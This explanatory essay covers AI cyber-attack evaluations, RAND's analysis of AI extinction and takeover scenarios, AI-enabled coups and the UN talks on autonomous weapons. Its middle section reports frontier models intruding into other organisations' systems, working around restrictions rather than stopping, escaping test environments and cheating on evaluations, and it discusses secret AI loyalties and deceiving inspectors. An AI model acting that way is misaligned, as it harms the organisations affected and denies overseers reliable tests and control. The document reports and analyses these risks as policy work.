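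OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. The slightly older GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 it completed, and GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in none. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

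The models' methods matter more here than the score. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools when something didn't work. With torpedoes and drones, people had to notice the problem and change the weapon, but in this test the models adapted on their own, within a single run and without anyone retraining them.

But the defense didn't adapt to the intrusion, because the network had only automatic protection software, with no security staff or AI system to respond. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards. The network lacked some standard protections and the latest security updates. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended, though no login details. The simulated company was also small and had no real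 employees.

In the first section's table, this test would count as a very capable machine against a passive opponent. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which helped review the network's design, said the results provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The centre also noted that the test network may be more secure than many real ones. The lack of a security team in the test is therefore little reassurance to an organisation with weaker controls and no overnight monitoring.

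Fifteen hours gives an alert team plenty of time to notice something, but the low cost of each run helps the attacker. If the team stopped nine runs out of ten, an attacker who could keep trying would need 22 runs for a 90 percent chance of at least one success. At $168 each, those runs would cost less than $4,000. This assumes that the runs are independent, which is too generous to the attacker because a competent team would learn from the first few.

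A perfect score in one setting is also weak evidence of reliability in others. A model with a 78 percent chance of success on each attempt would still score 12 out of 12 about one time in 20. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a different set of tests, in which GPT-6 Astra had a 59 percent success rate on scenarios that required it to plan, adapt and recover from failures, up from 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On real software and hardware, it succeeded in 63 percent of attempts on the easy challenges and 39 percent on the hard ones, and it solved none in the top category.

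AISI regards its results as a minimum, because more money, better supporting software or a human partner could improve them. In OpenAI's framework for deciding when a model needs extra precautions, a model reaches the "Critical" level for cyber capability if it can carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a broad goal. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, the company said it couldn't rule out that the model had reached this level. Like the AISI test, the definition covers whether a model can get in, but not what happens when somebody fights back.

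The part of the technology that Dubber and Lazar called weakest has improved greatly in about 18 months. Zero Energy didn't test the rest of their scenario. The models didn't have to copy themselves, hide for months or survive an attempt to remove them, and they had no power station to disable.

The risk from people who use such models is closer. ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms* reports that the NCSC expects repeated AI-powered attacks on British infrastructure within two years, probably by hostile states. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, attributed this to "vulnerabilities that have been tolerated for far too long" rather than to new methods of attack invented by AI. If he is right, much of the harm will fall on organisations that could have protected themselves with existing measures.

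Some defences work no matter how clever the agent is. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing networks into separate parts, keeping records offline, and making sure people can still run essential services by hand. A water company whose staff can operate the valves manually can keep supplying water while its computers are down. Many operators haven't kept this ability because it costs money and they trust their outer defences.

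### RAND's four requirements

Vermeer, a physical scientist, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the RAND team hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. The team asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would want to.

They concluded that it would need all of the following, and would fail if any were missing:

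- the objective of causing human extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to survive and keep operating without people to maintain it
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid detection

Three of these four requirements are abilities that would probably arrive together. A system capable of running factories without people, for example, would most likely be good at persuading people too. If each requirement had a 50 percent chance of being met, multiplying those chances would give about a 6 percent chance of meeting all four, which would make extinction look less likely than it is. The fourth requirement, the objective of killing everyone, is different because greater ability doesn't by itself give a system that objective.

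Deception serves a different purpose in each of the three scenarios the team examined. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* quotes much of the report's reasoning.

| Scenario | What persuasion or deception would achieve | The RAND team's conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Convince leaders that they have to launch, through false messages about an enemy or false technical data | They found no plausible route to extinction |
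| Engineered disease | Get people to do physical work that robots can't yet do | They couldn't rule extinction out |
| Deliberate overheating of the planet | Hide a huge industrial effort, its purpose and its effects | Extinction is physically possible, but AI's part in it is unclear |

In the nuclear scenario, a lie might have to last only until a leader gives the order to launch. RAND's reassuring verdict is based on the number of survivors, not on how hard it would be to deceive a leader. Even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the war and the nuclear winter. Such a war could still kill billions. The system wouldn't have to want human extinction or be able to survive without people. It might not even have to deceive anyone, since a false alarm might be enough to start the war.

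An AI system trying to overheat the planet would have to arrange the production of hundreds of millions of tonnes of very powerful greenhouse gases. It would also have to deceive thousands of people for years, including inspectors, workers and atmospheric scientists, which would take much more than one successful bluff. If the chance of exposure were only 1 percent a month (an invented figure), the plan would have about a 30 percent chance of staying hidden for ten years.

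The disease scenario falls in between. The RAND team thought an AI system would need either human help or capable robots for the physical work, so better robots would reduce its need to deceive anyone. The system would also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves, while the workers who run its power stations and data centres were dying. Even a disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could be enough for humanity to recover.

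### Objections to the RAND report

Critics have objected that the RAND team chose the three methods it studied, and that a system much more intelligent than people might find a fourth that no researcher has thought of. This is true, but hard to act on, because it would apply to any list of methods, however long. The objection would be stronger with an example. The team did consider combinations of methods, and acknowledged that these would make extinction more likely.

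A better objection is that an AI system could take control without killing very many people. Critics point to the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. It killed about 1,150 people, and a country of roughly nine million surrendered after about one death for every 8,000 inhabitants. After a takeover, an AI system could do anything with the survivors, at any pace. If so, the important threshold is loss of control, which may be far lower than the threshold for extinction.

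The bombing didn't conquer the Netherlands by itself, though. A German army was already inside the country, and the Dutch had no good way to remove it. A system that could destroy a city but had no forces on the ground might cause terror without gaining control of anything. To govern people who don't want to obey, it would need soldiers or something that could replace them.

Critics also argue that an AI system could get help by spreading persuasive stories or paying people. This supports RAND's fourth requirement more than it undermines it, but suggests that the requirement is easier to meet than it sounds, because a person who does a small, ordinary job for an anonymous employer may never ask what it's for.

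Vermeer writes that someone could plausibly create a system with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. He still opposes halting AI development as a precaution, partly because people value AI's benefits. This conclusion has probably annoyed the critics more than the four requirements did.

### What models have already done without permission

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), they would need to get much better at planning on their own over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real systems and resisting shutdown. Some of these abilities are easier to find now than when the safety report came out.

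In several incidents in 2026, models acted outside their instructions. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude got into other organisations' systems, and that OpenAI said a combination of its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. During a routine AISI test, agents took what AISI called "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations". In August the NCSC warned of unsanctioned actions by frontier models and, in some cases, "human-like deceptive behaviour on the open internet".

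*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

The pattern in Anthropic's report looks more like a system pursuing an assigned task too persistently than one trying to harm humanity, which none of these accounts describes. Eshelman and Derrick had such systems in mind when they argued that software could become an adversary without hostile intent. The behavior also isn't necessarily deception, because getting around a barrier doesn't in itself give anyone a false belief. Cheating on a test comes closer, because the testers may believe that the model has a skill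 it lacks. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

The first requirement for RAND's scenarios still seems to be unmet, while the fourth is partly met. Dubber and Lazar's scenario doesn't need the first. An agent that a government had built to attack infrastructure would already have a destructive task, and if it worked around restrictions as Claude did, it could pursue that task beyond the intended target. Models escaped from test environments at organisations that study this problem, which makes escape from a military laboratory easier to believe. The incidents don't show that an escaped model could survive for long while people were trying to remove it.

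### If the army were already made of robots

People who seize power by force usually need soldiers to obey them. In August 1991, Soviet officers who were trying to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev wanted special forces to storm the Russian parliament building. The troops refused, and the coup collapsed within days. A robot army could remove this obstacle, because whoever controlled its software wouldn't have to persuade soldiers or lie to them about their orders.

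In a second, related RAND study, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) consider what could happen if millions of household robots, self-driving vehicles and drones came under hostile control. They think robots with good mobility, skilful hands and enough onboard computing to run artificial general intelligence (software that can do any intellectual task a person can) could be "one software update or hack away" from a robot insurgency. The attacker might be a foreign state or a rogue AI agent. A flaw shared by every robot of one model would let the attacker take over all of them at once, for the same reason that a cardboard box can fool every copy of a detector.

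In that scenario, hacking replaces the deception in the earlier RAND report, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the robots to do anything. The attacker still has to conceal the takeover until it is complete, because owners who learned of it early could pull out the batteries.

Vermeer and colleagues recommend giving each robot only the abilities its job requires, because a hijacked vacuum cleaner can do much less harm than a hijacked humanoid. They also suggest allowing software updates only through a cable at an authorised charging station, which would make it much harder to change millions of robots at once. They would ban armed, generally capable robots from all civilian uses, but accept that armed forces might have them. They exclude robots that an enemy state builds for war. This leaves out much of the problem of a robot army, which would have the most dangerous mix of abilities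 and would already be armed.

Such an army would still meet only some of RAND's four requirements. It would give its controller physical force and greatly reduce the need to persuade or deceive people during an attack. It wouldn't supply an objective, and it couldn't keep operating without people unless robots also mined the metals, made the chips and repaired the power lines. Robot soldiers therefore do much more to enable a takeover than to enable extinction, since someone who wants to rule a country needs most of its people alive and at work.

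Today's armed forces don't come close to this. An AI system that took over the software of every Russian drone would still depend on thousands of people to supply and launch them, and those people could stop working once they understood what was happening.

A rogue AI system would also still need to deceive people earlier, while they were designing, buying and testing the robots. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought describe how a small group could use AI to seize power. In one version, a head of state openly builds forces that are loyal to him personally. In another, someone gives the AI systems a secret loyalty that stays hidden until the coup. A rogue system that helped to write the software for its successors might make them secretly loyal to itself.

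Plotters who relied on an AI system's secret loyalty would have to deceive far fewer people than those in an ordinary plot. To use invented numbers, if a coup depends on misleading 10,000 soldiers, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding out and raising the alarm, someone almost certainly will. If it depends on misleading 20 engineers and inspectors, the chance of exposure at the same rate is only 2 percent. Inspectors should be better than soldiers at noticing hidden instructions, but even if each of the 20 had a 1 in 50 chance, the plot would survive about two times in three. The quality of inspection would then matter more than almost anything that happened on the day of the coup.

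How clever the machines must be depends on who is behind the plot. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, describes the kind of system that could seek power for itself. It would have to outperform the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking, persuasion or military strategy. It would also have to make and carry out plans, and understand how power over people would help those plans succeed. A system with this understanding would have a reason to hide its aims, because people who discovered them could switch it off.

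A robot army would lower the first of these requirements, since a system that could hack the robots wouldn't need to be a great persuader. It would still need to plan and to understand power. In a human-led coup, though, the plotters do the planning and understand what power is for. Their robots need to recognise a government building, follow orders and keep working when people resist. Very robust robots might be enough for that, even if they had no cunning.

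Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems to refuse to help with coups, which would restore some of the protection that the Soviet troops provided in 1991. But the systems would then have the difficult task of judging which orders are lawful during a crisis, when two people may both claim to be president. A robot that can refuse orders could also refuse one it should obey, and it might not stop when its commanders tell it to.

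Designers could require several independent people to approve an attack but let any one of them order the robots to stop. That would make an accidental massacre or a rogue commander less dangerous, but a plotter who controlled a single stop order could switch off the forces defending the government.

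## The treaty talks on autonomous weapons

Since 2014, governments have met in Geneva to discuss whether international law should require human control over autonomous weapons. Such control depends on a weapon's design, because a commander can order a robot to stop only if someone designed it to obey. The governments have agreed on a description of the weapons and a list of possible rules, but they haven't agreed to make the rules binding.

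The main proposals are based on different assumptions about how clever the weapons are. A ban on weapons that target people would mostly affect simple machines, such as a drone that attacks anyone its camera detects, while a ban on unpredictable weapons would mostly affect machines whose behaviour can change after launch. Supporters of a rule on human control intend it to cover both.

### The Convention and its consensus rule

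The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Separate protocols contain its rules for particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains. The 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a new protocol. They first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked a group of government experts to write "elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding.

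In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a campaigner accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress. But a text that Russia, China and the United States have all accepted may influence countries that build these weapons, whereas a treaty without those three might not. Opinio Juris' *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) suggests that even governments opposed to a treaty may want an agreed text. One likely reason is that progress in Geneva keeps the subject in a forum where they have a veto.

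### What the experts agreed in September 2026

The experts adopted their report on the night of 4 September, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. Their chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, summarised it for member states the following week, in remarks transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The elements consist of:

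- a characterization of lethal autonomous weapon systems
- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and restrictions
- a requirement for control and human judgement, with measures for exercising them
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which depend on people being able to understand its use and expected effects
- measures on responsibility and accountability

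International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them.

The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the experts' December draft, described weapons that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. According to the United Nations transcript, in den Bosch stated for the record shortly before the group adopted the final version that the characterization depends on what a system is capable of, whatever its purpose or main function. It sets no minimum level of intelligence, so a drone with a fixed list of shapes to attack would qualify as readily as one that learns.

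He also explained that a weapon falls outside the characterization if the people planning the attack have themselves identified a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. Naming only a category and leaving the system to determine which objects in it to attack is not enough. For example, a drone sent after five tanks that an officer has seen in a wood would fall outside the characterization, but it would be covered if it were sent to attack any tank in the wood.

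On this reading, terminal guidance alone still doesn't make a drone an autonomous weapon, but Ukraine's middle-strike drones probably qualify, because their operators choose only an area. The defence ministry says a person always decides whether to use them, but that wouldn't change their classification. The capability test may also cover a weapon that could select its own targets, even if its operators always select them.

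The group removed a lot of material to reach consensus. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and some other states insisted on changes to widely supported provisions. The final version does not mention the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, which is the ability to reconstruct how a weapon came to attack what it did.

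Delegates had argued over these terms all year. In January some complained that previously agreed language on predictability, reliability and traceability was missing from the draft, according to Reaching Critical Will, which monitors disarmament talks. By July the draft required all four qualities, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) welcomed this in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026).

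The remaining requirement is weaker. Robert in den Bosch told delegates on 3 September that understanding was difficult to ensure, so his revised draft would ensure only that people could understand, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). An army might meet that standard by providing an excellent manual, even if nobody read it.

The text is also non-binding. Türkiye joined the consensus on the understanding that "must" in the text refers only to states' existing obligations.

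### Two more years

The Review Conference, which members hold every five years, opened on 16 November and ended early on 21 November. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon. Seven of them, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had formally proposed negotiating a treaty, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

Treaty supporters argue that existing law leaves gaps in accountability because it places obligations on states and individuals, not on machines (in den Bosch, *Progress on rules for lethal autonomous weapons urgently needed*, The Straits Times). Austria thought the September text fell well short of what it wanted and said that another mandate only to deliberate would not settle the open issues. Ukraine has tested its own fully autonomous drones, but LB.ua lists it among the countries that supported or would accept a protocol.

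Russia holds that existing law already applies in full and that nobody has made a convincing case for further restrictions. Its delegation told other members in September that autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide for itself how people control them. It also said that discussing the subject in another forum would be counterproductive.

The United States likewise prefers national guidelines to binding international rules, and sought flexibility on how people exercise judgement, according to The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. US objections seem narrower than Russia's. On 3 September the American delegate said the draft dealt well with the need to prohibit some weapons and regulate others, and that the remaining work was mainly to state the law correctly. The United States may therefore object less to prohibitions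 than to a treaty that enforces them.

The conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should be a binding protocol. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, who called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one. Diplomats said some formal sessions were cancelled because of Russia's procedural objections, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ: Συμφωνία για νέες συζητήσεις περί αυτόνομων όπλων εντός διετίας* (2026). A diplomat from a country that wants new law called the result disappointing but said it could have been much worse.

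Moving from "elements" to an instrument is progress. But the members will still decide by consensus in 2028, so a government that refused binding rules this year can refuse them again.

The treaty's supporters could instead negotiate without the objectors, as governments did with the Mine Ban Treaty. In October, in a UN General Assembly committee where no country has a veto, 163 states backed a call for negotiations. A separate treaty could be much stricter, but Russia and the United States would probably stay out of it, as they did with the mine treaty.

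### Five rules and three weapons

We can compare the proposed rules by applying them to three weapons. The first is a mine-like drone that flies to a set area, lands on a roof and later attacks the first person its camera detects. The second uses terminal guidance to follow a vehicle that a pilot has marked. The third, which is hypothetical, searches an area for military vehicles and updates its own recognition software as it flies.

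| Proposed rule | Mine-like drone | Drone with terminal guidance | Weapon that learns in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| No autonomous weapons that target people | Banned | Not covered, because a person chose the target | Allowed, unless it learns to attack people |
| No weapons whose effects users can't anticipate and limit | Depends on where it waits and for how long | Usually allowed | Probably banned unless something limits what it can learn |
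| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks | Banned | Not covered | Allowed until it learns to attack other vehicles |
| Limits on time, area and number of attacks | Can greatly reduce the danger | Little effect, since the software steers only briefly | Leaves it less time to learn the wrong thing |
| Only a human may change the targets or the mission | No effect, since it never changes them | No effect | Bans learning that changes what it attacks |

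The ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people would cover autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", however sophisticated the trigger. That wording is very close to the Mine Ban Treaty's. The ban would also cover weapons whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic combat situation where such weapons wouldn't put civilians, the wounded or surrendering soldiers at serious risk. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire them.

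If software eventually recognises surrender better than a frightened soldier does, the ban would exclude a weapon that could have saved lives. But the ban also has a justification that doesn't depend on how good the software becomes. An armed group that got hold of the weapon might be able to remove the part that recognises surrender and keep the part that finds people.

A ban on targeting people would not cover some weapons that kill them. The Russian drone at the Zaporizhzhia petrol station, for example, was apparently looking for an object, not a person. Another ICRC proposal would cover that case by restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, radars and warships. A petrol station can become a lawful target only through its use, purpose or location, and these can change. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers but has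 gone back to carrying civilians by the time the weapon strikes. Earlier drafts included the restriction to objects that are military by nature, but the July draft contained neither that restriction nor a ban on targeting people.

Existing law forbids deliberate attacks on civilian objects, so opponents can fairly ask what a new rule would add. The rule would mainly make violations easier to prove. Investigators would only have to show that the attackers had sent an autonomous weapon to attack something other than military equipment, not what they believed about a target such as a petrol station.

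### Predictable machines with unpredictable victims

The July draft prohibited using autonomous weapons if people cannot anticipate and limit the weapons' effects in an attack as the law requires. This rule concerns a weapon's effects, which can be unpredictable even when its behaviour isn't, so it is not limited to advanced AI. For example, a mine behaves predictably, but the person who lays it doesn't know who will step on it.

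Suppose an officer checks an abandoned village, finds no civilians and sends in the mine-like drone. If there is a 5 percent chance each day that a family comes home (an invented figure), the chance that one has returned is about 0.2 percent after an hour and 64 percent after 20 days. The officer could anticipate the attack's effects at first, but after 20 days nobody can, even though the drone hasn't changed. In this case a time limit protects civilians more than better software would.

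Singapore argued that a weapon's legality depends on what its users can expect, not on perfect prediction. That seems right, since nobody can predict exactly where an artillery shell will land. But this argument leaves open how large an error the law should tolerate, and the ICRC acknowledged that the draft set no maximum area or duration for a weapon's operation.

### What human control requires

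A rule on human control appeals to treaty supporters partly because it doesn't depend on how clever the weapon is. In their final week of talks, the experts argued about whether control had to continue after launch. The United Nations transcript of one session records a proposal that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air defences may have only seconds to stop an incoming attack, too little time for anyone to intervene usefully.

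Israel objected to the phrase "human judgment and control" because it might suggest continuous supervision, and preferred "control and human judgment". The later text used Israel's word order. In the first version "human" plausibly applies to both nouns, but in the second it applies only to judgment. Britain supported the change, arguing that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an army needs. Portugal had argued that control must be inherently human.

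The ICRC said the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a particular attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. An officer can do this with an air-defence gun by checking the sky for civilian aircraft and switching on the automatic mode for a few minutes, but not with a drone that will wait three weeks on a roof. So in practice, human control over a simple weapon mostly means limiting where and for how long it can operate.

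Delegates disagreed about how firm these limits should be. Canada said the measures should depend on context and need not all be met. The ICRC considered all of them necessary, though the details would vary by attack. Bangladesh warned that permissive wording could make essential safeguards optional. Under Canada's reading, an army might satisfy the rule with a careful decision at launch and no time limit, which would leave the family in the village unprotected.

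### When learning helps civilians and when it doesn't

A weapon that learns poses a problem beyond time and place, because it may change after the officer has made the decision. ICRC (2026), a legal position paper, warns that when machine learning changes how a weapon functions after activation, its users may be unable to understand, predict or explain what it does. The paper concludes that such a weapon may be indiscriminate by nature, which would make it illegal under existing law.

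But learning could also protect people. If an army stops using pickups and farmers start driving them again, a drone whose fixed software targets pickups will keep attacking them until engineers update it. A drone that learned from what it saw might stop sooner. UN General Assembly resolution 80/57 warns that autonomous weapons could spread to armed groups, but it also recognises that new technologies could help protect civilians in certain circumstances.

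An invented example shows how the two considerations conflict. On every mission, a drone that doesn't learn wrongly attacks 5 percent of the civilian vehicles it meets. A drone that learns wrongly attacks only 1 percent on 19 missions out of 20, but on the other it learns the wrong thing and attacks 60 percent. Its average is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 60, or about 4 percent, so over a long war it would harm fewer civilians than the drone that doesn't learn.

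A government counting casualties might choose the learning drone, but the law applies to each attack, and the officer who launches the drone doesn't know whether this is the twentieth mission. The average also depends on each drone going wrong separately. If the drones share what they learn, they may all go wrong on the same day.

Testing is harder too. Engineers would need 59 test missions to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one bad mission. Even then, they would have tested the software as it was at the start of each mission, and a weapon that kept what it learned would be running different software by its tenth mission in the field. The July draft called for tests in realistic and varied conditions, which would help with ordinary changes, but an enemy who worked out how the weapon learned could teach it something false.

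The simplest compromise is to let the weapon adapt only between missions, when engineers retrain and retest it, much as Ukrainian companies do now. This keeps its behaviour fixed during an attack, but makes it slower to respond to a new decoy.

Another approach is to let some parts of the weapon learn and freeze the rest. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged the experts to keep a measure ensuring that only a human can change a system's targets and mission parameters. Türkiye's statement on the last day suggests a version of this measure survived. Türkiye understood the final text to allow autonomous functions, including navigation and self-protection, within limits a person had already authorised. On that reading, a drone could learn to dodge interceptors but not to attack a new kind of vehicle.

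This would remove the most worrying kind of learning, but it wouldn't make the effects fully predictable. A drone might learn that it survives longer by flying low over houses, which would endanger the people there if someone shot it down.

### How anyone would check

Arms inspectors can count warships and missile silos because they are large and have few other uses. A drone that selects its own targets, however, may look exactly like one that a pilot steers, because the difference is in software that can run on a cheap, ordinary computer. The capability test makes inspection even harder because it requires evidence about what a drone could do as well as what its owner says it does.

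Sampling would help a little. If 1 percent of an army's drones carried forbidden software, inspectors who examined 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. But the army could load the software after the inspectors left. Governments also don't want to show anyone their code. Türkiye stated for the record that nothing in the September text should require states to share source code or training data. Governments have a good military reason to refuse, because an enemy with a copy of the software can search it for weaknesses, as researchers did with the Go programs.

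Supporters of a treaty can reply that it could limit something easier to observe than code, such as the number of weapons. Inspectors could look for factories and large stockpiles, as Stuart Russell has suggested. But Russia and Ukraine use drones by the million, and people still pilot most of them. Neither country would accept a cap on all drones, and a cap on autonomous ones would again require inspectors to tell them apart from piloted ones.

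The ICRC and several states wanted to restore the text's limit on the number of attacks. If the limit applied to each weapon, one person could still launch ten thousand drones that explode on impact, because each drone makes only one attack. A limit per operator or per mission could prevent this.

Investigators can check limits on target types if they recover a drone with readable code, as they did in Zaporizhzhia. Encryption could make the code unreadable, but a weapon's size and warhead also indicate what it was built to attack. For example, a drone carrying a few grams of explosive was not built to destroy tanks.

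Armenia wanted the text to cover transfers and the risk that weapons end up with someone other than the buyer. Shipments of finished weapons are easier to track than software because they generate contracts and customs records. Transfer controls would be less effective against groups that assemble weapons from commercial parts and copied code. The chair had also dropped a paragraph on manufacturing, which Austria, Belgium and Brazil regretted.

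Limits on use may be the most practical of these, because investigators can examine an attack after it happens. They would want to know who launched the weapon, over what area and for how long, and what it detected before it struck. Records kept by the weapon or its control station could provide much of this information. A traceability requirement would have given investigators grounds to request these records, so its removal in September weakened what looked like the most workable approach to verification. Even with that requirement, a drone that sends nothing back and destroys itself on impact might leave no record.

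A ban can work without inspectors. The Convention's protocol on blinding lasers has no inspection system, and armies seem to have largely complied with it, but they may not have wanted blinding lasers very much, whereas they clearly want autonomous drones. A government could comply with a ban on them for years and then load new software onto the drones it already had, so there might be no illegal stockpile to find before the first attack.
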